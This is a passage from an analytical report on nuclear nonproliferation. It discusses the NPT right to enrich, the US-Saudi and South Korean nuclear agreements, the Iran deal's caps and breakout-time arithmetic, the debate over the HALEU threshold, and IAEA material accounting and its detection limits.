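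The Carnegie Endowment's evidence answers Russia's claim about authority well, but it reveals little about how thorough the monitoring was. Inspectors can read scientific papers, follow purchases and ask to visit a suspicious building, but without an Iranian declaration of its relevant equipment, they had no inventory to check. Amano wanted such a baseline declaration, according to *U.N. Nuclear Agency Counters Trump Objections to Iran Deal* (Manson, 2017). He also said that his inspectors had reached every location they needed and that people exaggerated the value of visiting military sites. Such visits might turn up a test chamber or an X-ray machine, but a simulation program fits on a laptop and would be hard to find this way.

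### Does the "inalienable right" include enrichment?

Section T restricted one country, but governments also disagree about what the NPT allows every country to do in the name of peaceful use. Article IV protects the "inalienable right" of all parties to develop "research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes without discrimination", provided they conform with Articles I and II.

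The treaty's text and later practice both support the view that this right includes enrichment. The article contains the word "production" and excludes no technology. Article III requires safeguards on special fissionable material, which includes enriched uranium, wherever a state is producing, processing or using it. That requirement would make little sense if non-nuclear states could not produce the material. Brazil, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands all enrich uranium under safeguards, and Foster told the Senate before the treaty took effect that doing so would not violate it. The Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that campaigns against the spread of enrichment, accepts that a non-nuclear party such as Saudi Arabia can legally enrich under safeguards.

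Opponents of a right to enrich point out that Article IV never mentions enrichment, as Wendy Sherman, the chief American negotiator with Iran, told senators in 2013. The article guarantees a right to nuclear energy, and a country can run reactors for decades on imported fuel, as most do. The right also covers only peaceful purposes. A government that enriches to get a bomb fails that condition, and one that has hidden its work from inspectors has given others reason to doubt its purpose. Some critics go further and argue that no enrichment plant can count as peaceful if its owner could make enough material for a bomb before anyone had time to respond.

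Much of the quarrel comes from using "right" to mean both a freedom and an entitlement. The NPT does not forbid safeguarded enrichment, so a party in good standing is free to do it, which is hard to dispute given the text and the practice. But that freedom does not by itself entitle the party to a plant. Article IV promises the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge, which leaves suppliers plenty of room to refuse a particular sale. A government may also agree not to enrich, and the UN Security Council can order it to stop, as it ordered Iran in 2006.

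The complaint about discrimination remains under this reading. The NPT divides its members into five nuclear powers and everyone else, and suppliers divide the non-nuclear states again. The United States, for example, gave Japan advance consent to reprocess spent fuel but has withheld comparable freedom from South Korea. Iran has long objected to restrictions that other non-nuclear states do not face. To address this objection, the 2015 deal provided that, after successful implementation, Iran's program would be treated like that of any other non-nuclear party. The six powers also secured a clause stating that the deal's terms set no precedent for any other state.

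### Asking buyers to give up enrichment

Suppliers can avoid the argument over Article IV by putting a condition in the contract. Under Section 123, a partner needs American consent before it enriches or reprocesses material obtained through the agreement, but it can still enrich other uranium with other equipment. Under the stricter "gold standard", the partner gives up enrichment and reprocessing altogether. The United Arab Emirates accepted this condition in 2009 but kept the option to renegotiate if another country in the region got better terms.

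Saudi Arabia refused the same condition through more than a decade of talks, and in July 2026 it signed an agreement without it. The Arms Control Association, which reviewed the text after the administration sent it to Congress in August, describes a path to enrichment in stages:

1. A joint study lasting two years examines enrichment in Saudi Arabia, including the commercial case and the risk of weapons proliferation.
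2. The kingdom may then enrich uranium covered by the agreement if both governments "agree in writing", at first to no more than 5 percent.
3. A further joint study could raise the limit to 20 percent.

According to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, reprocessing also requires prior American approval, and the agreement forbids military use. The United States would not share centrifuge designs. Press reports describe a "black box" plant that Americans would build and run. Those terms are not in the agreement, but they may be in two classified side letters. The Wall Street Journal reported that if the study concludes against enrichment, Saudi Arabia could pursue it after ten years, alone or with another supplier.

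President Donald Trump posted that the deal does not allow enrichment, NucNet reported, but the text contains a route to it. He also said that the deal depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognized Israel. The text does not mention the accords.

AP's *US and Saudi Arabia sign new nuclear agreement* (2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio defended the agreement, saying the United States would not make a deal with any country that led to a risk of proliferation. As a senator, he had co-written a bill that would have required Saudi Arabia to give up enrichment and reprocessing. Supporters argue that if Washington refuses, Russia or China will help the kingdom on looser terms. The Arms Control Association doubts they would, since neither has supplied the technology so far and both could earn more by selling fuel.

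The critics have good reason to worry about precedent. Saudi leaders have said they would seek a bomb if Iran got one, and the kingdom has not accepted the IAEA's stronger inspection rules. The Emirates could now invoke their clause. Iran will also find it easier to refuse a long halt to enrichment if its neighbor may begin within a few years. But the agreement does not yet permit any enrichment, and Washington keeps a veto over its own material and technology. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (December 3, 2026) forecast that the agreement would take effect later that month, although the incoming Democratic Congress could make it harder to carry out.

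South Korea has run reactors for decades, and its existing agreement with the United States provides a route to enriching uranium to below 20 percent if a joint commission approves. Washington long opposed using that route, but in November 2025 the two governments published a fact sheet supporting a "process that will lead to South Korea's civil uranium enrichment", as quoted in Yonhap's *FM, US energy secretary reaffirm need for progress on uranium enrichment*. The Arms Control Association says the arrangement would not include American enrichment technology.

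The talks opened in June 2026. According to Reuters' *US, South Korea discuss nuclear cooperation in security talks*, South Korean officials described their enrichment plans as purely civilian and commercial, and put nuclear-powered submarines on a separate track because those are a military use. The two sides then made no progress for months. *Seoul’s deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington* (Ji, 2026) traces the delay to slow progress on the $350 billion that South Korea had agreed to invest in the same package, so the delay had more to do with money than with the meaning of "peaceful".

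The Saudi agreement sharpened South Korean resentment. In July, The Korea Times' editorial *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) called the American position inconsistent. The comparison with Saudi Arabia is awkward for Washington because South Korea accepted the stronger inspection rules in 2004. On December 4, 2026, South Korea's ambassador to the United States said the talks could resume soon, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Washington's response to Cabinet reshuffle restrained but positive, Seoul’s U.S. envoy says*. Until the two governments agree on new terms, South Korea needs American consent to enrich or reprocess material covered by the existing agreement.

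## Setting enrichment caps and stockpile limits

The Saudi and South Korean agreements set their enrichment limits as percentages, which are much easier to enforce than rules about what the uranium is for. If an inspector finds uranium enriched to 60 percent at a plant with a 5 percent cap, the government has broken the rule whatever its reasons, and other countries can learn of the violation before a bomb is built.

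A purity cap therefore stands in for the use rule by forbidding a measurable step toward a weapon, but it also blocks some harmless uses. A research reactor in Tehran that makes medical isotopes needs fuel enriched to 19.75 percent, and Iran had given this as its reason for enriching to almost 20 percent. The 2015 deal, reproduced in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), capped Iran's enrichment at 3.67 percent and removed that civilian reason by providing for foreign suppliers to fuel the reactor. If no company would sell the fuel, the six powers had to deliver the uranium themselves, about 5 kilograms at a time. They would send each new batch only after the IAEA had verified that Iran had used the previous one.

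A cap on grade achieves little by itself, though, because even ordinary reactor fuel is most of the way to weapon-grade uranium.

### How much of the work each grade represents

Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU). The number of SWU depends on how much uranium goes in and comes out, and at what concentrations, but not on the type of machine.

An enrichment plant splits its feed into an enriched product and a depleted leftover called tails. Let F, P and T be the masses of feed, product and tails, and let f, p and t be the share of uranium-235 in each. No uranium disappears, so:

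F = P + T

F·f = P·p + T·t

The work is then:

SWU = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture gets purer in either direction. The formula therefore measures how much better separated the isotopes are at the end than at the start.

Producing one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 percent from natural uranium at 0.711 percent, with tails at 0.3 percent, requires about 218 kilograms of feed and leaves about 217 kilograms of tails. The value function V is 1.76 for the product, 5.77 for the tails and 4.87 for the feed, so the enrichment takes about 193 separative work units (SWU). The IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 corresponds to 27.8 kilograms of uranium at 90 percent, which takes about 5,360 SWU to produce.

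The same formula gives the work that remains if a government starts from uranium it has already enriched:

| Starting material | Share of the work already done | Work left for one significant quantity | Uranium needed at that grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | None | 5,360 SWU | 6,060 kg |
| 3.67% | 64% | 1,920 SWU | 740 kg |
| 5% | 71% | 1,540 SWU | 530 kg |
| 20% | 90% | 510 SWU | 126 kg |
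| 60% | 98% | 130 SWU | 42 kg |

As the last column shows, the early stages take most of the work because they process the most material. The plant must process six tons of natural uranium to reach 3.67 percent, but only 740 kilograms of uranium remain to be enriched after that, and only 126 kilograms at 20 percent. The physicist John Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026), did the same calculation for a 93 percent product and got nearly the same shares, with 71 percent of the work done at 5 percent enrichment and 97 percent at 60. A simple count of the uranium-238 atoms removed would suggest that 86 percent of the work is done at 5 percent enrichment, because it treats every atom as equally hard to remove.

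These figures depend on how much uranium-235 a plant leaves in the tails. According to Holdren, tails usually contain between 0.2 and 0.4 percent, and plants choose the level by comparing the price of uranium with the cost of enriching it. A government in a hurry would choose a higher level, which uses more uranium but requires less enrichment work. With tails at 0.4 percent, a significant quantity takes about 4,730 SWU instead of 5,360, but uses eight tons of natural uranium instead of six.

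The table shows negotiators how much closer to weapon-grade uranium a higher cap would bring a country. Raising the cap from 5 to 20 percent, which a later joint study could do for Saudi Arabia, removes two thirds of the enrichment work remaining between the permitted material and weapon-grade uranium. The table also shows why a cap on enrichment level needs a cap on quantity, since a country allowed to hold unlimited uranium at 3.67 percent can legally complete 64 percent of the enrichment work for any number of bombs.

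### The limits Iran accepted

The Iran deal capped grade, stock and enrichment capacity together. Most of the time limits ran from January 2016, when the deal took effect.

| Subject | Limit | Duration | Due to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enriching centrifuges | 5,060 machines of Iran's oldest model, the IR-1, all at Natanz | 10 years | January 2026 |
| Research using uranium | Four newer models only, in small numbers | 10 years | January 2026 |
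| Grade | 3.67 percent | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Stock | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at up to 3.67 percent, or the equivalent | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Fordow | No enrichment and no nuclear material | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium | None | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Reprocessing of used fuel | None, except to make medical and industrial isotopes | 15 years | January 2031 |

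Fordow is an enrichment plant that Iran built inside a mountain, where it would be hard to bomb. Iran could keep 1,044 IR-1 centrifuges there, for a total of 6,104 installed across the country. It could use up to 348 of the Fordow centrifuges to make isotopes of other elements, and the rest had to stand idle. Iran did not have to destroy its thousands of surplus centrifuges. It stored them at Natanz, where the IAEA monitored them.

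The deal limited centrifuge research because Iran could otherwise have kept to the cap on the number of machines and still multiplied its capacity with better models. Ten machines of a better model can do the work of dozens of IR-1s. Iran could test the IR-4 in groups of up to ten and the IR-5 one machine at a time. It could test up to 30 each of the IR-6 and IR-8 only after eight and a half years. Engineers could model new designs on computers, but for ten years they needed the Joint Commission's approval to build a prototype for testing. Iran also had to remix the enriched and depleted gas from its IR-6 and IR-8 test cascades (linked groups of centrifuges) so that research did not become a second source of enriched uranium.

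The stock limit was 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin. About a third of that weight is fluorine, and *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* (Albright and Burkhard, 2020) gives the uranium content as 202.8 kilograms. Uranium in other chemical forms counted too, so Iran could not avoid the limit by turning gas into powder. It had to dilute any excess or sell it abroad in return for natural uranium. Finished fuel from Russia did not count, since it was for Russian-supplied reactors. Fuel made in Iran counted unless a technical group agreed that Iran could not readily convert it back into gas.

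The technical group therefore had to use judgment, even though the limit was a number. The Joint Commission also exempted some stocks from the count without publishing the amounts, as Albright and Burkhard point out. As a result, outsiders could not fully check the headline figure against what Iran held.

### Estimating breakout time

The caps were all meant to lengthen Iran's breakout time, which is the time a state would need to produce enough weapon-grade material for one bomb from its known stocks and equipment. The Obama administration wanted at least a year. Albright and Burkhard estimate that Iran's breakout time was 2.2 months before the deal took effect, when it had more than 18,000 IR-1 centrifuges and 14 tons of low-enriched uranium.

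Other governments need this time to notice a violation and respond. In the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, written shortly before the deal, Olli Heinonen expected the IAEA to notice an open violation within about two weeks and its board to need another week or two. If Iran hid its work, inspectors would depend on environmental samples, and two rounds of laboratory analysis would take at least three months. He thought this might leave other governments only three or four months to act. A dispute with Iran over what counted as a breach could take up many more months.

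A rough estimate of the breakout time under the deal needs only the SWU figures above and some assumptions:

- Iran wants one significant quantity at 90 percent and leaves 0.3 percent in the tails.
- It uses up its permitted stock of 300 kilograms of hexafluoride, all at 3.67 percent, and makes the rest from natural uranium.
- It runs only the 5,060 permitted machines, which start at once and never break down.
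- Each machine delivers 0.75 to 0.9 SWU a year. Heinonen reported 0.75 to 1 for the machines that Iran had installed.
- No work or uranium goes to waste.

The calculation then has four steps:

1. One significant quantity takes 5,360 SWU from natural uranium.
2. The stock contains about 203 kilograms of uranium, or 27 percent of the 740 kilograms needed at that grade. Each kilogram represents 4.66 SWU of past work, so the stock saves about 940 SWU and leaves 4,420.
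3. The machines deliver between 3,800 and 4,550 SWU a year.
4. Dividing the work by the yearly output gives a breakout time of 11.6 to 14 months.

At a full 1 SWU per machine, the estimate would be about ten and a half months. Setting the tails at 0.4 percent would also shorten it by more than a month. "About a year" is a fair summary, but it sounds more precise than it is.

Albright and Burkhard reached 12.4 months with a more detailed method, and the US government's figure was 12. The match with the simple calculation is partly luck, because Albright and Burkhard assume that Iran would bring its stored IR-1 machines back into service during the breakout, which shortens the time, but also correct for the inefficiency of Iran's centrifuge cascades, which lengthens it. They warn that calculations that assume ideal cascades give times too short for Iran. They aim to estimate a realistic worst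 case rather than the most likely outcome.

### How the time shrinks

Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each cap contributes. The times below assume that each of the 5,060 IR-1 machines produces 0.9 SWU a year.

| Situation | Work needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| No enriched stock at all | 5,360 SWU | 14 months |
| The deal's limits | 4,420 SWU | Just under 12 months |
| The deal's limits, plus 1,000 stored machines of a newer model, the IR-2m | 4,420 SWU | 6 to 7 months |
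| A stock of 1,100 kg of hexafluoride at 3.67% | 1,920 SWU | 5 months |
| A stock of 300 kg of hexafluoride at 20% | 510 SWU | 6 weeks |
| A stock of 300 kg of hexafluoride at 60% | 130 SWU | 10 days |

Enrichment level has by far the largest effect on breakout time. If Iran had kept to the limits on stockpile weight and centrifuges but enriched the same 300 kilograms to 20 percent, its breakout time would have fallen from a year to about six weeks. The shortest times in the table are minimums, because operators would also need time to rearrange their equipment.

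About 1,100 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.67 percent is enough for one significant quantity, roughly the amount needed for a bomb once enriched further. A larger stock does not bring the first bomb closer, but it provides material for more bombs. Iran's 14 tons before the deal would have been enough for about eleven, according to Albright and Burkhard.

The official breakout estimate is weakest on the IR-2m centrifuges, about 1,000 of which Iran had in storage. Albright and Burkhard estimate that each produces about 3.6 SWU a year, at least four times the output of an IR-1, so returning them to service would almost double Iran's capacity. Allowing three months to reinstall them, they estimate a breakout time of seven to eight months. They write that Energy Department officials privately acknowledged several times that the 12-month figure left these machines out. Supporters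 of the deal rarely mentioned the omission in public.

The omission looks hard to defend. A government trying to build a bomb quickly would have every reason to use its best available machines, and Iran reinstalled a group of IR-2m centrifuges soon after it began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019. A breakout time of seven or eight months would still have been a great improvement on two. But the strength of a cap on capacity depends on what happens to the surplus machines, and storing them is a much weaker guarantee than scrapping them.

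### What breakout time leaves out

Breakout time, by definition, covers only known stocks and equipment. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* acknowledges that US intelligence agencies thought Iran would more likely use secret plants if it decided to build a bomb. Specialists call this secret route a "sneak-out". Heinonen lists past surprises, including the Soviet centrifuge program, which went undetected for years, and North Korea's advanced centrifuge plant.

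Albright and Burkhard estimate that if Iran secretly moved enough low-enriched uranium to a hidden plant with 3,000 IR-2m centrifuges, it could have enough weapon-grade uranium for a bomb in about three months. Iran once planned to install about that many at Natanz, and nobody outside the country knows how many of these machines it made.

The stock limit also helps against secret plants, although dealing with them is the inspectors' job and was never the purpose of caps. A hidden plant works fastest if it starts with uranium that a declared plant has already enriched. If it could take only 300 kilograms of hexafluoride, it would have to do about 4,420 SWU of work instead of 1,920. By simple arithmetic, that would lengthen the time from about two months to about five. Iran would also need several tons of natural uranium that the inspectors did not know about.

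A government can also exceed a limit little by little, which Heinonen calls a "creep-out". In his example, Iran's stock of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.5 percent should have been below 7.5 tons under the 2013 interim deal, but none of the later IAEA reports showed it below that amount. Small excesses are awkward for the other parties because no single one seems worth a crisis.

Critics of the measure also object that once Iran had enough gas for a bomb, it would still have to turn the gas into metal, make the other parts and fit the weapon to a missile. The Arms Control Association says this would take several months or longer, and Holdren reports that respectable estimates range from a month to a year. The association also doubts that any government would leave the NPT for a single untested weapon. A government that waited until it had enough material for several weapons would need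 more time and run a greater risk of exposure.

Albright and Burkhard agree that the extra time could be substantial but still leave it out of their estimate. Enrichment needs large plants that inspectors can visit, while the later work could be done in small secret workshops, and parts of it years in advance. They conclude that producing the material is the only step other governments can dependably block. They add that if Iran had enough low-enriched uranium, it would produce the second bomb's worth of material faster than the first, because more centrifuges would be running by then.

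Breakout time is a poor forecast of when a country will have a usable weapon, and politicians who present it as one are misleading the public. It is a much better estimate of how long other governments have before they lose their last good chance to intervene.

### Limits with an end date

Many opponents of the Iran deal accepted that its caps were useful but objected that they would expire. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, warned that Iran could begin building IR-6 and IR-8 centrifuges from the deal's eighth year, which would give it a "surge capacity" as soon as the first limits ended.

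The deal's numbers support this warning. From the end of year 8, Iran could make 200 machines of each type a year, but without the rotors they need to work. After year 10 it could make complete machines, and by then it might have 800 awaiting rotors. If each eventually delivered the 6 to 10 SWU a year that Holdren gives for Iran's newest generation, the 800 would provide 4,800 to 8,000 SWU a year, more than all 5,060 permitted IR-1s combined.

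The Arms Control Association replied that further agreed limits would hold Iran's total enrichment capacity steady in years 11 to 13. The limits on enrichment level and stockpile size would last until year 15. The IAEA would continue to monitor the production of centrifuge rotors for 20 years and of uranium ore concentrate for 25, so a sudden expansion would be hard to hide. This answers the fear of a jump in capacity in year 10 but only postpones the larger problem.

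The larger problem is the enrichment capacity needed for a commercial program, which the deal's preface describes as the eventual goal. Holdren calculates that one large power reactor needs about 146,000 SWU a year. Iran's permitted machines could have supplied about 3 percent of that, and Russia already supplied the fuel for Iran's only power reactor. A plant big enough to fuel one such reactor could do the enrichment work for a significant quantity in about two weeks, starting from natural uranium. A limit on machines therefore can't keep breakout time at a year if it also allows a commercial fuel industry.

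Germany and the Netherlands have enrichment plants far larger than that, and few people worry about their breakout times. A capacity cap is therefore a response to distrust of a particular government. The six powers wrote in the deal's preface that carrying it out would "progressively allow them to gain confidence" in Iran's purposes. An expiry date makes sense if distrust will fade in this way, but anyone who thinks the government will simply wait will expect the danger to return on that date.

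Iran would probably not have accepted permanent caps, since it insisted on eventually being treated like other NPT members. The realistic alternative to a cap of 10 or 15 years was a shorter one, or none. The United States left the deal in 2018 and Iran began exceeding the limits a year later, so nobody found out whether 15 years would have been long enough.

### The dispute over the 20 percent line

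Iran's promise to have no highly enriched uranium relied on the usual threshold of 20 percent enrichment. *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025), from IPFM, an international group of experts on nuclear materials, traces that threshold to a 1954 American export decision. The United States was about to sell research reactors abroad, and the reactors worked better with more highly enriched fuel. Lawrence Hafstad, who ran reactor development at the Atomic Energy Commission, passed on advice from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory that uranium enriched to 10 percent was unsuitable for any practical weapon. He recommended exporting nothing above 20 percent.

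Hafstad proposed limiting how much uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent any one country could hold. The limit fell from 100 kilograms at 10 percent enrichment to 31 kilograms at 20 percent. The original rule thus capped both enrichment and quantity. The first exports complied with it, but officials later dropped the quantity limit and kept the 20 percent cap. The IAEA came to classify all uranium enriched to less than 20 percent as material that needs further enrichment before it can be used in a weapon.

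Even the simpler rule, the 20 percent limit on enrichment, lapsed during the Cold War. To win allies, the United States and the Soviet Union supplied about forty countries with research reactors that ran on weapon-grade fuel. The United States revived the limit for new reactor exports after India's nuclear test in 1974. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States and Russia began jointly converting the exported reactors to fuel enriched to 19.75 percent.

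Uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent is now called high-assay low-enriched uranium, or HALEU. For decades it mattered little, because research reactors use small amounts. Many of the companies designing small power reactors now want to use it in bulk. *The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium* (Kemp, Lyman and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) argues that use in these larger amounts makes the old 20 percent limit unsafe. Richard Garwin, who helped design the first hydrogen bomb, was a co-author.

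They estimated that a state could make a practical weapon from uranium enriched above about 12 percent, without enriching it further, and that a single reactor might hold enough. If so, a country with a stock of this fuel would be "only days away from a bomb". They asked Congress to commission a new study by the weapons laboratories, with an independent review. In the meantime, they favored capping the enrichment of power reactor fuel at 10 to 12 percent. They also wanted large quantities of any richer fuel that companies went on using to be protected against theft like highly enriched uranium. Current rules for HALEU are designed to detect a theft early, while the stricter standard requires guards to prevent one. Lyman (2025), in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*, examined how much HALEU should trigger that standard.

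The American Nuclear Society (2024), the nuclear industry's professional society, objected in an open letter that research reactors had used such fuel for more than 60 years with no sign of diversion. It called the "days away" claim inflammatory and said that making a weapon from the fuel would be highly complex and for some fuels impossible. It also complained that Kemp and colleagues had prejudged the result of the study, and argued that the United States should not redefine weapons-usable uranium on its own, since the IAEA sets the current definitions.

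The long safety record is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from research reactors with small amounts of fuel, while the dispute is about power reactors that would hold hundreds or thousands of kilograms. The argument about acting alone is stronger in principle, but the 20 percent enrichment limit began as an American export rule that others later adopted.

Cosgrove and Read (2024) gave a more detailed reply in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*. They doubted the weapons estimate and accused Kemp and colleagues of quoting selectively. Both sides cite J. Carson Mark, a former head of Los Alamos's theoretical division, who told Congress in 1984 that a weapon using uranium enriched to 10 percent was conceivable. Cosgrove and Read add that he meant conceivable on paper and called the penalties "quite tremendous".

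Their argument about cost is better. Kemp and colleagues wrote that many reactor designs could go ahead under a lower cap with only modest economic consequences. Cosgrove and Read traced this claim to the proceedings of a workshop on very small reactors, which hardly discussed enrichment and cannot support a claim about reactors in general. Some designs could adapt to fuel enriched to less than 10 percent, but the smaller high-temperature reactors could not. Fast reactors, which do not slow down their neutrons, need more than 12 percent if they run on uranium. Their designers might switch to plutonium instead, which would hardly reduce the danger.

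Outsiders cannot settle whether HALEU is directly usable in a weapon, because the best evidence is secret. But a large stock of it is a problem in the hands of a buyer that can enrich uranium, even if Kemp and colleagues are wrong about direct use. Enriching uranium to 19.75 percent takes about 90 percent of the work needed to reach weapons grade, and a country with as many centrifuges as Iran had under the deal could do the rest in six or seven weeks. It would first have to convert the fuel back into gas, which is harder for some fuels than for others. If a buyer has no enrichment plant, the risk depends almost entirely on whether HALEU can be used directly.

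This makes a single percentage look too crude. Hafstad's combined limits on grade and quantity reflected the real risk better, although a modern reactor would exceed them many times over. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for nuclear weapons and nonproliferation, seems to accept part of this. In January 2025 its head, Jill Hruby, replied in *Science* that the risk depends on the type of reactor and the enrichment, quantity and form of the fuel. In the letter, which NNSA (2025) published, she also said the agency was finalizing plans to commission a report from the National Academies. The report has apparently not come out.

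Meanwhile the fuel program has gone ahead. NNSA's *DNN Sentinel* (2026) describes diluting surplus weapons uranium into HALEU for industry as part of the work of the agency's nonproliferation office. IANS's *China holds edge in advanced nuclear fuel* (August 2026) reported findings by Congress's audit office that only Russia and China can now produce HALEU at scale, and that Washington has awarded two companies $1.8 billion to catch up. The Department of Energy expects American demand to reach 50 metric tons a year by 2035 and about 500 by 2050. If governments lower the cap after companies have built reactors that run on HALEU, the owners will have to redesign them, where possible, or shut them down.

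## Counting material and looking for what was not declared

Every limit in the Iran deal depended on someone outside the Iranian government counting the uranium. The IAEA does this counting in most of the world. It reported that in 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities (IAEA, 2025).

Inspectors verify where nuclear material is and how much there is. The IAEA infers peaceful use from this, because if all the uranium a state has declared is still in its reactors, factories and stores, none of it is in a bomb. The inference is more reliable about past use than future use, since a government can keep all its uranium where it was declared and still plan to use it in a bomb later.

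### The state's declaration

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the standard kind for an NPT party without nuclear weapons, the government must first declare its nuclear material and run a national accounting system. It divides its plants into material balance areas. The operator of each plant measures the material entering and leaving each area and keeps a ledger of receipts, shipments, production and losses. The government reports the changes to the IAEA, whose staff compare each country's reported exports with other countries' reported imports.

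The government must also supply the design of each plant. Inspectors compare the building with the drawings, choose where they will measure, and keep checking for changes until the plant has closed permanently. Under the original rules, a government could wait until about 180 days before nuclear material first arrived. A later version, modified Code 3.1, requires the design as soon as the government decides to build. This gives inspectors years to plan, and makes it much harder for a government to justify a half-built plant it has not declared.

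Iran has declared 22 facilities and one smaller location, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). But Iran stopped applying modified Code 3.1 in 2021, and it is the only state with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement that does not apply the code.

### How much, and how soon

If one significant quantity of declared material goes missing, the IAEA wants to notice in time for other governments to act. The quantities and conversion times below come from the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary, and the timeliness goals come from the 2001 edition. The agency was still using the one-month goal for highly enriched uranium in 2025.

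| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal bomb parts | Goal for noticing a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same | One month |
| Plutonium or HEU in used fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg, as above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

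The conversion times assume the worst case, in which the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. On that assumption, the one-month goal is too slow, because the IAEA could meet it for separated plutonium and still discover the loss after the state had finished the metal parts.

The figure for low-enriched uranium is also set high. Reactor fuel containing 75 kilograms of uranium-235 could yield nearly three significant quantities of weapon-grade uranium, by the same calculation that gives Iran's breakout time. The whole stock that Iran could keep under the 2015 deal contained only about 7.4 kilograms of uranium-235, so inspectors checking that cap had to account for much smaller amounts than ordinary safeguards require.

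### Measuring a sample

A fuel assembly for a power reactor has a serial number, so inspectors can count assemblies individually. Powders, liquids and gases are harder to count, because somebody has to weigh them and find out what is in them. Inspectors can get a quick estimate without opening a container by holding a detector against it to pick up gamma rays or neutrons. For a precise figure, they take a small sample and send it to a laboratory.

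They seldom have time to measure everything, so they choose containers at random. Suppose a store holds 200 containers with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each. For one significant quantity to be missing, at least four would have to be empty. The IAEA's formula for the number to check is:

n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of containers, D is the number that would have to be empty, and β is the risk the IAEA accepts of missing the loss. For a 90 percent chance of finding at least one empty container, β is 0.1, and inspectors must check 88 of the 200. A 50 percent chance requires 32 checks, and a 20 percent chance requires 11. The IAEA uses all three levels, depending on how much assurance it wants.

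Even the lowest level has some deterrent value, since the government does not know which containers the inspectors will pick. The formula holds only if a check always identifies a container with something missing. A quick radiation reading can distinguish a full container from an empty one but may not detect a small shortage. Inspectors therefore combine many quick readings with a few precise measurements.

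### The material balance

At least once a year, in most plants, the operator stops to take stock, and inspectors verify the result. They then compare the stock with the ledger:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the difference between the stock the books show and the stock measured at the end of the period (PE). The books show the stock at the beginning of the period (PB), plus everything added (X), minus everything removed (Y). Suppose a fuel factory starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 500 and ships 480. Its books show 120 kilograms. If the operator measures 118, the MUF is 2 kilograms.

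A plant that handles powder or liquid almost always has some MUF, because no scale or laboratory is perfect. In a store of numbered items, the MUF should be zero, and anything else needs an explanation. The IAEA expects a standard error of about 0.5 percent at a plutonium fuel factory. On 500 kilograms, that is 2.5 kilograms, so a MUF of 2 kilograms is no reason for suspicion. The expected error is 0.2 percent for uranium enrichment, 1 percent for plutonium reprocessing, and 25 percent for stores of waste, where the material is mixed with other waste.

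Material also sticks to the equipment. By 1994 about 70 kilograms of plutonium, nearly nine significant quantities, had built up inside a fuel factory at Tokai in Japan. The IAEA was satisfied that the plutonium was in the plant, but the operator had to shut the plant down, take equipment apart and clean it out to bring the discrepancy below about 10 kilograms.

### When the error is bigger than a bomb

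A percentage error that is harmless in a small plant is a serious problem in a large one. Japan designed its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho to separate about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year. A 1 percent measurement error in a plant of that size gives the yearly balance a standard error of 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

Inspectors then have to decide how large a shortfall justifies an alarm. If they set the level low, they will accuse honest operators. The IAEA usually accepts a false alarm rate of about 1 percent. If measurement errors follow the usual bell curve, the consequences are as follows:

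1. A plant that has lost nothing will show a shortfall of more than 186 kilograms in one balance out of a hundred, so that is where the alarm level must be.
2. The real loss would have to reach about 289 kilograms, or 36 significant quantities, before the balance had a 90 percent chance of raising the alarm.
3. If a single significant quantity were missing, the chance of an alarm would be 1.3 percent, hardly more than if nothing were missing at all.

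Accepting more false alarms does not help much. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect would still be about 234 kilograms, and a country with 20 honest plants would on average face one false accusation a year.

Taking the balance more often makes sudden losses much easier to detect. In one month the same plant would handle about 667 kilograms, with an error of about 6.7 kilograms. The smallest sudden loss that inspectors could detect with 90 percent probability would then fall from 289 kilograms to 24. This estimate is optimistic because it leaves out the difficulty of measuring the plutonium inside the pipes and tanks of a running plant. Testing twelve times a year also raises the chance of at least one false alarm to about 11 percent.

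Frequent balances are less useful against a slow loss, and how much less depends on the kind of error. Random errors partly cancel out, so twelve monthly errors of 6.7 kilograms would add up to only about 23 kilograms over the year. But if a badly calibrated instrument reads 1 percent too high every month, the errors don't cancel and the total is back to 80 kilograms. Real plants have both kinds of error, so the IAEA also tracks the cumulative MUF over several years. At the Tokai reprocessing plant, the cumulative shortfall over 25 years was put at 206 kilograms until Japanese officials recalculated it as 59 kilograms in 2003.

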